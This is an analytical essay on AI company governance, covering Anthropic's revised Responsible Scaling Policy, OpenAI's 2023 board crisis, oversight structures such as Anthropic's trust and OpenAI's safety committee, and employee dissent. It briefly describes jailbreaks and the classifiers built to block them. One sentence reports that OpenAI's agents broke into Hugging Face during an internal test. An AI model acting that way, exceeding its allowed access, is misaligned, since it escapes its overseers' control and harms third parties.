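Anthropic still has to delay such highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither rule applies when a rival with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind. The first rule resembles the result of the race model, in which the leading company can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

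In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.0 had also allowed this, but permission to pause does not oblige Anthropic to do so. The contents page of a fourth revision, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of 8 July, still lists the commitments that depend on competitors.

### Karnofsky's original aims

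Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the general idea of such policies. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its own, and joined full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. In February, he started arguing for the change that became version 3.0. He speaks for himself rather than for Anthropic, and says he bears significant responsibility for the result.

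He says he originally had three goals. The first was to get staff to work harder on safeguards, because a company would be embarrassed not to have one ready after publicly calling it necessary. The second was to try out practices that governments could later turn into law if they worked. The third was to help people agree on how dangerous the models were, by having companies tie their tests to specific dangers.

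A long voluntary pause wasn't among Karnofsky's main goals. METR's first description of the idea included an escape clause, under which a developer might continue if it had exhausted its other options and its rivals' progress was too dangerous. The developer would have to tell its board, employees and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky thinks people mistook Anthropic's policy for a promise to stop unilaterally, and he blames Anthropic for giving that impression. But people had good grounds for reading it that way, since Anthropic had stated the commitment in bold type and its emergency exception was much narrower than METR's.

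### A safeguard that needed the whole company

Karnofsky's best example of the old policy working is Anthropic's defence against people who want Claude's help with chemical or biological weapons. These people often use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. To stop them, Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and Claude's answers. Karnofsky says the researchers prioritised this work largely because the RSP required strong resistance to jailbreaks.

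After the classifiers were invented, engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, and adapt the products whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. The companies that resell Claude had to run the same protections. A failure at almost any of these points could have let dangerous requests through.

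Many of the people involved were busy with other work and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The RSP made clear to all of them that Anthropic's leaders had publicly committed to this goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, met regularly with people across the company, and Karnofsky advised teams on what they needed to do. He believes that without something like the RSP, only some departments would have made preventing jailbreaks a priority, leaving Claude poorly protected. In Cyert and March's account, each department pursues its own goal, but here a written policy gave several departments the same one.

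Putting the defences in writing also helped. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it thought its level 3 safeguards were good enough. When people later proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky saw this work from the inside, and his account of how it happened is detailed enough to be convincing. His claim that it wouldn't have happened otherwise is harder to assess. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it noted that some other companies had built similar classifiers. They may have been following Anthropic's example, but they may also have shown that a developer can build such classifiers without so demanding a policy. Anthropic also described the cost of its level 3 safeguards as reasonable. The example is therefore good evidence that a policy can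 direct people's effort, but much weaker evidence that it can make a company accept a large loss. Karnofsky himself isn't sure that the work deserved so much of the company's attention.

Karnofsky is less positive about the policy's effect on computer security. It helped Anthropic expand its security staff, but it also focused them on preventing theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One major project limited how much data could leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to copy such large files. He considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have protected it from many kinds of attack.

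### Why he wanted to drop the pause

The next safety levels were much harder to meet. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its models from government-backed hackers, and perhaps stop those governments from jailbreaking them. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing these protections within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet that deadline without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest security standard in the report as "currently not possible".

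He says this made the policy less motivating. The level 3 goal for jailbreaks had been difficult but achievable. For the next level, staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which most people do faster when trying to beat their own record than when trying to beat the world record.

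The policy also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they decided a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to slow down or stop, at great cost and, Karnofsky thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models weren't dangerous enough to cross those thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

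Anthropic's log gives some support to this worry. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have had milder consequences than those Karnofsky feared most. The company added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. When the evidence is this unclear, an assessor under pressure can more easily give a convenient answer.

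But the pressure came from what the company would lose by pausing. By abandoning the duty to pause, Anthropic made an honest assessment easier but less likely to stop anything. Karnofsky accepts this tradeoff because he expects candid reports to be more useful than a promise he thinks would eventually fail. Whether he is right depends on what executives do after reading an alarming report.

He also doubts that a unilateral pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this uncertainty to last, and thinks a company that paused in the meantime would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He would support a pause in some future situations,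 but he doesn't trust himself to define them in advance.

Karnofsky denies that the revision responded to a recent loss of hope in regulation. He says he had given up expecting sufficient rules some time before, and that the main purpose was to correct mistakes in the policy's design. That may well be true of his motives in February 2026, but his argument still depends on politics, because he says a slowdown might make sense if the rest of the industry would do the same. He also recalls that Anthropic adopted the RSP when hopes for regulation were near their peak, shortly before a British summit on AI safety and an American executive order. The promise would have looked like less of a sacrifice then, since governments might soon have required the same of everyone.

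### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic emphasized competition more than Karnofsky did. It attributed the change to a collective action problem like the one in the race model. It argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also cited unclear evidence of danger, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that were very hard to meet alone.

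Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* summarizes a TIME report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the board approved the new policy unanimously. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also said, in a part of the interview that Futurism quoted, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

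These explanations are compatible if they account for different choices. Competition explains well why Anthropic gave up an unconditional pause, but it explains poorly why the company did so in February 2026, before the hardest requirements applied, and why it added public goals and Risk Reports. Karnofsky's dissatisfaction with the old policy explains those choices much better. Anthropic could also have kept the promise on paper by writing easy requirements for level 4, but it says it rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

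In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. He still thought it had broken them, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a weaker commitment is worse. But a promise is valuable partly because people can plan around it. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of its commitment to pause, or a rival who copied the policy, might have lost something even if the new version is better.

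Other critics think the rules never prevented Anthropic from doing what it most wanted, which was to keep training and releasing more powerful models. They expect the company to abandon any precaution that would delay a model by months once it faces the financial cost. In their view, reports and outside reviewers don't change this, because Anthropic can carry on despite their warnings. Its defenders reply that it also supports regulation that would bind every developer, but the critics consider those proposals too weak to stop a dangerous race.

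As far as is publicly known, Anthropic never paused under the old policy. We should expect this whether the rule was empty or effective, because the threat of a pause was supposed to make staff finish the safeguards in time, as they did for level 3. The critics' best evidence is that Anthropic changed the rule before a model needed safeguards the company couldn't provide, which would have been the decisive test. Karnofsky replies that abandoning the rule at the last moment would have looked even worse and would have taught other companies to drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

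### Would someone else have dropped it?

The first substitution test is to imagine someone else in Karnofsky's post. If Anthropic had hired a different policy adviser in 2025, that person would still have found requirements the company didn't think it could meet alone. Amodei and the board would still have had to choose between a long pause and a weaker rule. They approved the change unanimously, so Karnofsky probably wasn't the only reason for it. But they voted after he had argued for the change for about a year, so the vote doesn't show what they would have thought without him.

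Another adviser might well have made different choices. Anthropic could have kept the old rules until it needed an escape clause, which Karnofsky says wouldn't obviously have been wrong. It could also have published Risk Reports while keeping its commitment to pause. He opposed this because he thought the threat of a pause would distort the reports, but someone who cared more about the company's reputation for keeping promises could have disagreed. Competition may have made some retreat from the commitment likely, but Karnofsky had a large influence on when it happened and what replaced the old rule.

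A different chief executive might have had even more freedom, and could have kept the 2023 promise to arrange Anthropic's finances so that it could pause. The governance commitments in version 3.0 contain no such promise. Anthropic's computing contracts grew sharply in the six months when it rewrote the policy, but that growth can't fully explain the rewrite, because Karnofsky had been pressing for it since early 2025.

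The second test is whether the same people would have decided the same way elsewhere. Karnofsky helped promote policies with an escape clause while working with METR, before he joined Anthropic, so his belief that careful developers shouldn't slow down alone didn't come from his job there. He also hopes other companies will adopt policies like version 3.0, so he would probably have recommended something similar at another developer. But his objection to rigid commitments grew out of trying to carry out Anthropic's.

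Amodei led Anthropic both when it made the commitment and when it withdrew it, so the change must have come from the company's situation, from what he had learned, or from a shift in his priorities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Several rivals' policies already made allowances for careless competitors. This suggests that Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause for an industry-wide reason, although that reason could as easily be a belief the companies shared as a constraint they all faced.

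The competitive explanation doesn't account for why Anthropic refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse in 2023, when it also had competitors. Karnofsky's explanation leaves out how much the flaws he describes depend on competition. A duty to pause distorts people's judgement only if pausing would be very expensive, and it would have been much less so if rivals had to pause too.

Version 3.0 also gives Anthropic's leaders more discretion. Under the old policy, a test result was supposed to stop training unless the board changed the rules. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether the risk is acceptable. When Amodei announced the six-week delay of November 2026, he still opposed a general halt, but wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI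 model*. So whether Anthropic stops now depends more on what its leaders believe and on whether anyone can overrule them.

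## Who can overrule a chief executive on safety?

At most companies, the board of directors can formally overrule the chief executive. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss one who insists on releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

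Nobody changed OpenAI's rules during those five days. The directors had formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, but lacked effective power, the ability to make it last.

### Why suppliers can limit a board

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik offered a general explanation for such cases in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Under their theory of resource dependence, every organisation relies on others for money, materials and skilled people, and those suppliers gain influence over what it does. The dependence is strongest when the organisation can't work without the resource, the supplier is free to withhold it, and nobody else can provide it. A hospital board can dismiss its only heart surgeon, for example, but it then has to close the heart unit.

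Suppliers can also depend on the organization they supply. If the surgeon has nowhere else to work, she may accept the board's decision. The outcome depends on which side would lose more by ending the relationship, and managers can strengthen their position in advance by finding a second supplier or signing a long contract.

In 2023, OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, investors' money and about 770 employees, many with skills that any rival would have paid for. None of these groups had a vote on who ran the company. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its six directors chose their own successors. Four of them were enough to dismiss anyone, including the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board, and OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

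### Five days in November 2023

On a video call at noon on Friday, Altman learned that the board had fired him. The four directors who voted to fire him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. The directors also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned as OpenAI's president that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

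On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not because of malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Investors, including Thrive Capital, pressed the board to take Altman back. Thrive had been about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion and would have let employees sell some of their shares. According to press reports, the deal was now in doubt.

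Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati wanted him back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The first version had just over 500 signatures, and by the end of the day more than 700 of the 770 employees had signed. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

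Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman accepted an investigation and would return as chief executive, but not initially as a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new board whose other members would be Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat on the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation.

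### What later testimony changed

Later evidence gives little support to the many early accounts that presented the dismissal as a fight over safety, or to some readers' conclusion that the directors had panicked over a breakthrough. Those readers were responding to a Reuters report on 22 November that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery known as Q*.

Much of that evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, challenged its turn towards profit. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. At the start of a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the memo's material came from Murati, and he admitted that he hadn't checked some of it with the people it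 described. He thought the process had been rushed because the board lacked experience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the removal.

According to OpenAI's published summary, the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's dismissal, similarly attributed it to a loss of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders have to rely on the company's summary.

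Safety was still relevant. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that he had told Murati the legal department didn't think the new model GPT-4 Turbo needed review by an internal safety board. It also reported that the company's top lawyer didn't recognise this account. These allegations come mostly from people who opposed Altman. If they are right, the directors had decided that they couldn't oversee safety through a chief executive whose reports they didn't trust, and weren't trying to stop a particular model. A board that meets a few times a year has few other sources of information.

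The directors had also looked for support elsewhere. Sutskever testified that over the weekend they discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He recalled that the other directors favoured the idea more than he did, and that it failed after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger is a classic response to resource dependence, and this one would have brought in experienced managers and researchers just as OpenAI's own were threatening to leave, but it was far too late to start arranging it.

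### Did the directors have to lose?

By Monday night, the OpenAI directors' position was hopeless. If they had kept Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, they could have lost over 90% of the staff. Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and controlled the computers OpenAI relied on. Semafor reported that weekend that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment. Microsoft could hire the employees and continue the work with them, but the directors had no replacement for either Microsoft or the staff.

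This dependence already existed on Thursday, so it can't by itself explain why the dismissal collapsed. It explains why the threat by 700 employees was so effective, but not why they made it. Some were loyal to Altman, some stood to lose a great deal of money if the share sale failed, and some probably signed because everyone around them had. The signatories' own stated reason was that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests.

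Toner later explained that the directors kept the plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had found out. That is a good reason for secrecy before the vote, but it doesn't justify their choice to say nothing for the next four days. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, or feared a lawsuit. Employees had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without being able to examine the accusation against him.

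A better-prepared board might have kept Altman out. It could have interviewed him first, published a short list of incidents on Friday and called Nadella before the announcement. It could also have secured the support of Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence but later signed the letter against the board. Microsoft had reason to want a quick settlement because its products relied on OpenAI's models, and it might have accepted a new chief executive who could keep the staff. We can't know whether this would have worked, because employees would still have wanted to sell their shares and defend a popular leader.

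Dependence therefore made it hard to remove any successful chief executive of OpenAI, and the directors' own choices made it much harder to remove this one. Different directors in the same position could plausibly have got a different result, so structure alone doesn't explain the outcome. The case does show that directors need more than votes to overrule a chief executive. If they want to do so about a dangerous model, they will have to convince employees and suppliers within a few days, using evidence they have already collected.

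### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which has become a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. At the time of the change, the foundation owned about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

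Under the agreement with the attorneys general, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the company's own rules would permit the release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024. Altman, originally a member, left that year.

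This gives the committee a clear right to overrule Altman, which the Safety Advisory Group doesn't have. But its halting power is worded in terms of releases, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The committee could presumably order changes to training or testing under its broader power to reduce risks, although that power doesn't explicitly include stopping a training run.

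The committee also needs members willing to use its power. When the restructuring took effect, almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI agreed to add some separation between the two boards within a year. If the committee halted an important release, it would face the same dependence as the directors did in 2023, but a revolt would be less likely because stopping one model threatens employees much less than removing their leader.

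Its powers could also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. That is a guess, but the attorneys general can renegotiate the agreement.

### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it chose a different kind of overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the project, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the company's directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic calls the trust an attempt to "fine-tune" its governance for the challenges of transformative AI.

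Critics doubted early on that the trust could resist investors. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post based on the company's charter, was more reassuring. It interpreted the charter to mean that the trust's special share would last until the trust gave it up, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the share's powers before then. But in June 2026, Fortune still wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

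Anthropic then sought a second layer of control as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In August, the company was planning to give its founders extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that it had asked existing shareholders to approve the plan.

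The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October sets out five classes of stock. Investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class N shares have the same financial rights but normally no votes, and belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. The trust has a single Class T share, and Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, has a single Class F share. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which they can vote only on certain matters. Class T, F and E shares pay their holders nothing.

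| Decision | Who makes it | Who can't outvote them |
|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing a majority of the directors | The trust, through Class T | The founders and public shareholders |
| Electing the other directors | The founders, whose Class F share has 50.1% of the votes | Public shareholders, even if they all agree |
| Most other shareholder votes | The founders, in the same way | Public shareholders and the trust |
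| Appointing and dismissing the chief executive | The board | The trust and the founders, except by changing the directors they elect |
| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees, under the rules Anthropic described in 2023 | Shareholders |

If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the weight of the Class F share rises to keep it at 50.1% of the vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains from the final prospectus that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share and a majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. Four people can therefore settle most shareholder votes. If only three founders remained, two would be enough. When the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, so public investors have a real say only then.

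Founder control is meant to end once fewer than three founders remain, but press accounts differ on how quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives 90 days, while the Los Angeles Times column gives about three years. Libnanews describes 90 days followed by another 450, about a year and a half in total. This is probably the most reliable figure because it comes from the final version. The trust's share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' share disappears, so a hostile buyer couldn't quickly replace all the directors elected by ordinary shareholders.

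### Could the trust remove Dario Amodei?

If the trustees concluded that Amodei was about to release a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, they couldn't forbid it, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Nor could they dismiss him themselves (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They would first have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. The new majority could then block the release or appoint another chief executive, and the founders' 50.1% wouldn't count in either vote.

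The trust's power is therefore strong but slow, and suits a gradual loss of confidence much better than a dispute about a release planned for next week. The trustees also depend on others for information, though they receive Anthropic's regular Risk Reports.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, a serious conflict would end with the two sides competing for employees' support, as the one at OpenAI did. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign. The current rules make the trust safer from investors than the earlier ones did, but not from the people who run the company.

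The trust may also hesitate for legal reasons. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that directors chosen by the trust would still owe duties to stockholders, and so probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. He seems to have underestimated what the law permits. A public benefit corporation's directors may put safety ahead of profit if they have weighed both in good faith, and courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it. But directors who share Israel's view might still avoid drastic action.

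Another possible weakness is a lack of AI expertise. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. A fifth seat was empty. KSL reported that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees and committee members know a lot about running institutions and can ask specialists for advice, but they would probably struggle to argue back in a dispute with Anthropic's own researchers about whether a test result was alarming.

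### Do these structures keep investors out?

Companies with such structures often claim that these structures protect a safety mission from investors. The claim is largely true of Anthropic in the sense that shareholders can't vote the mission away. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning in its prospectus that Class A shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". An investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety can sell their shares but can't replace the directors. At OpenAI, the foundation's right to appoint directors has a similar effect.

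Public benefit corporation status allows directors to sacrifice profit, but hardly ever forces them to. It gives a cautious executive a defence against angry shareholders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over a failure to balance the company's aims. At a listed company, that means at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model can't sue on these grounds unless they also own enough shares, so the status gives the public almost no way to challenge a reckless executive.

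Voting rules also can't stop a company from depending on others for resources. Amazon and Google normally have no votes at Anthropic, but it still depends on them for computing power. Customers, lenders and employees with shares can all put pressure on a company without voting. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but it had influence because it offered jobs to OpenAI's employees.

Anthropic's founders also have a financial stake in the company, which leaves only the trustees without one. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and proxies. Together these shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, each holding would be worth around $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave them with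 about $4 billion each. A structure that shuts out other investors leaves these seven founders in charge, and they would lose a great deal if a long pause ruined the business.

### Freedom without accountability

Some critics accept that the founders are protected from outside investors but see that protection as the problem. In the Los Angeles Times, Michael Hiltzik wrote that shareholders could do nothing if management failed and would have to trust the founders to do right by humanity. Founder control gives a few people more options, but it gives no one else a reason to expect them to choose the safer ones, because the same 50.1% would protect them whether they halted training for six months or abandoned testing to overtake a rival.

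Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure would make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Most of the board is independent, however, as are all members of the audit and pay committees.

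Founders with extra votes are common in technology. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Companies with more than one class have also earned higher returns for their shareholders than those with one. But higher returns are not evidence that founders look after anyone other than shareholders, and outsiders would suffer most from a catastrophic model.

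Defenders can reply that ordinary shareholder control wouldn't make Anthropic safer, because most shareholders would probably vote for faster growth. This is a strong argument against giving investors more votes, but it doesn't justify leaving the founders without any other check. The trust is supposed to provide one. The trust's value depends on the situation Hiltzik found hardest to predict, in which the trustees decide that the founders have lost their commitment to safety and use their board majority against them.

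No one has publicly tested whether the trustees would overrule management. The trustees could make this easier to judge in advance by publishing the circumstances in which they would replace directors and by reporting when they had disagreed with management about a release. They could also secure the right to address employees directly in a crisis. OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove the chief executive in 2023, but they never made their case to the staff.

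## What can employees change by speaking up or leaving?

OpenAI's employees overturned their board's decision within five days in 2023, but nearly all of them acted together, and they were defending a popular chief executive. Staff who think their company is careless are usually a minority, and they want its leaders to give something up. They can object from inside or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organisation gets worse.

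### How leaving can weaken those who stay

Hirschman concluded that long-distance competition from lorries had helped to keep the Nigerian railway's service poor, although most economists would have expected it to force an improvement. The customers who cared most about quality had switched to lorries, which left the railway without its loudest critics, and public money covered the lost revenue.

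When employees can easily leave, a research team can lose the people most likely to push for caution. Suppose a team of ten recommends delaying a release if at least six members favor delay, and exactly six do. Three of those six resign in protest, and the company replaces them with people who are less worried. Only three votes for delay remain, so the team recommends release. If the people who left were also the best at arguing for delay, the remaining three will struggle to persuade anyone else.

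Being able to leave gives employees' criticism much of its force, because managers can ignore a critic who has nowhere else to go. Hirschman thought speaking up worked best when members could leave but were reluctant to, because loyalty kept them arguing and the possibility of their leaving made others listen. Employees who resign give up that threat, and they no longer see test results or attend the meetings where executives discuss them.

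Albert Hirschman noticed that some organisations go on affecting people who have left. Someone who dislikes a brand of toothpaste can stop buying it and forget about it, but a researcher who expects an employer's models to cause a catastrophe would still have to live through it after quitting. That is a reason to stay and argue, or to leave as publicly as possible so that the departure also serves as a protest.

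### Why researchers have leverage that other staff lack

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and every developer wants to hire them. In June 2025, Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that he was exaggerating, but neither disputed that such people were worth competing for. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin argues that developers respond to criticism partly because they fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and become harder to keep or replace.

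One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026, which would have stopped states from regulating much of frontier AI. After heavy criticism online, Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin thinks the promised changes still wouldn't let states halt training. The concession was clearly a response to the criticism, but much of that criticism came from outsiders, so we can't tell how much the fear of losing staff contributed.

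The people who label training data have much less leverage than researchers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) describes annotators who work to tight deadlines, often for outside vendors, and have few ways to object to instructions they think are biased. Their observations rarely reach the developer. An annotator may be as willing to speak up as a researcher and have better evidence of a problem, but the company can replace the annotator within a week.

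Competition pushes companies to release models quickly, but it also makes them bid for researchers, which gives those researchers some power to resist that pressure. Some successes by staff are therefore due partly to the market as well as to the individuals involved.

Researchers who make a company's models more capable have more leverage than safety staff, because losing them will probably slow the company down. Losing someone whose job is to find reasons for delay could speed it up. Safety staff who threaten to leave therefore depend more on publicity, or on colleagues in other teams who might follow them. Researchers' leverage may also be temporary. OpenAI's leaders have said they want to build an automated AI researcher, and if they succeed, the resignation of a human researcher will do the company less harm.

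### How responsible AI staff win support

Most research on dissent inside AI companies concerns less famous people than these. "Responsible AI" staff test products for bias, protect users' privacy and try to make models' decisions understandable. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 of them, from 19 organisations on four continents, about how their work was organised, how it ought to be, and what would have to change to get there. Companies mostly acted after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Staff often did the work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it under their employers' performance metrics.

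For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies, and found a gap between the companies' policies and their practice. They called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for new practices themselves. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns. Ethics was hard to measure in companies that rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Since procedures gave them little authority, they had to persuade colleagues one at a time. They took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem, and the risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

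Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Responsible AI teams were understaffed, had to fit into product teams' schedules, and met resistance from leaders when their proposals would cost money or delay a launch. Many employees burned out or chose other work. In Hirschman's terms, this is a form of exit that removes critics without anyone outside noticing.

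The same review also reports progress. Before 2023, fairness testing usually depended on an enthusiast or followed a public embarrassment. In later studies, more companies had dedicated staff and regular procedures, and some counted good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

Staff win resources by showing that their aims serve the company's. They promise to protect its reputation, point out that customers are asking for a feature, warn about a coming law, or offer tools that speed up the work. Two studies found that work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Legal arguments are especially effective in companies with strong compliance departments, and staff can use them before a law takes effect, as some did with the EU's AI Act.

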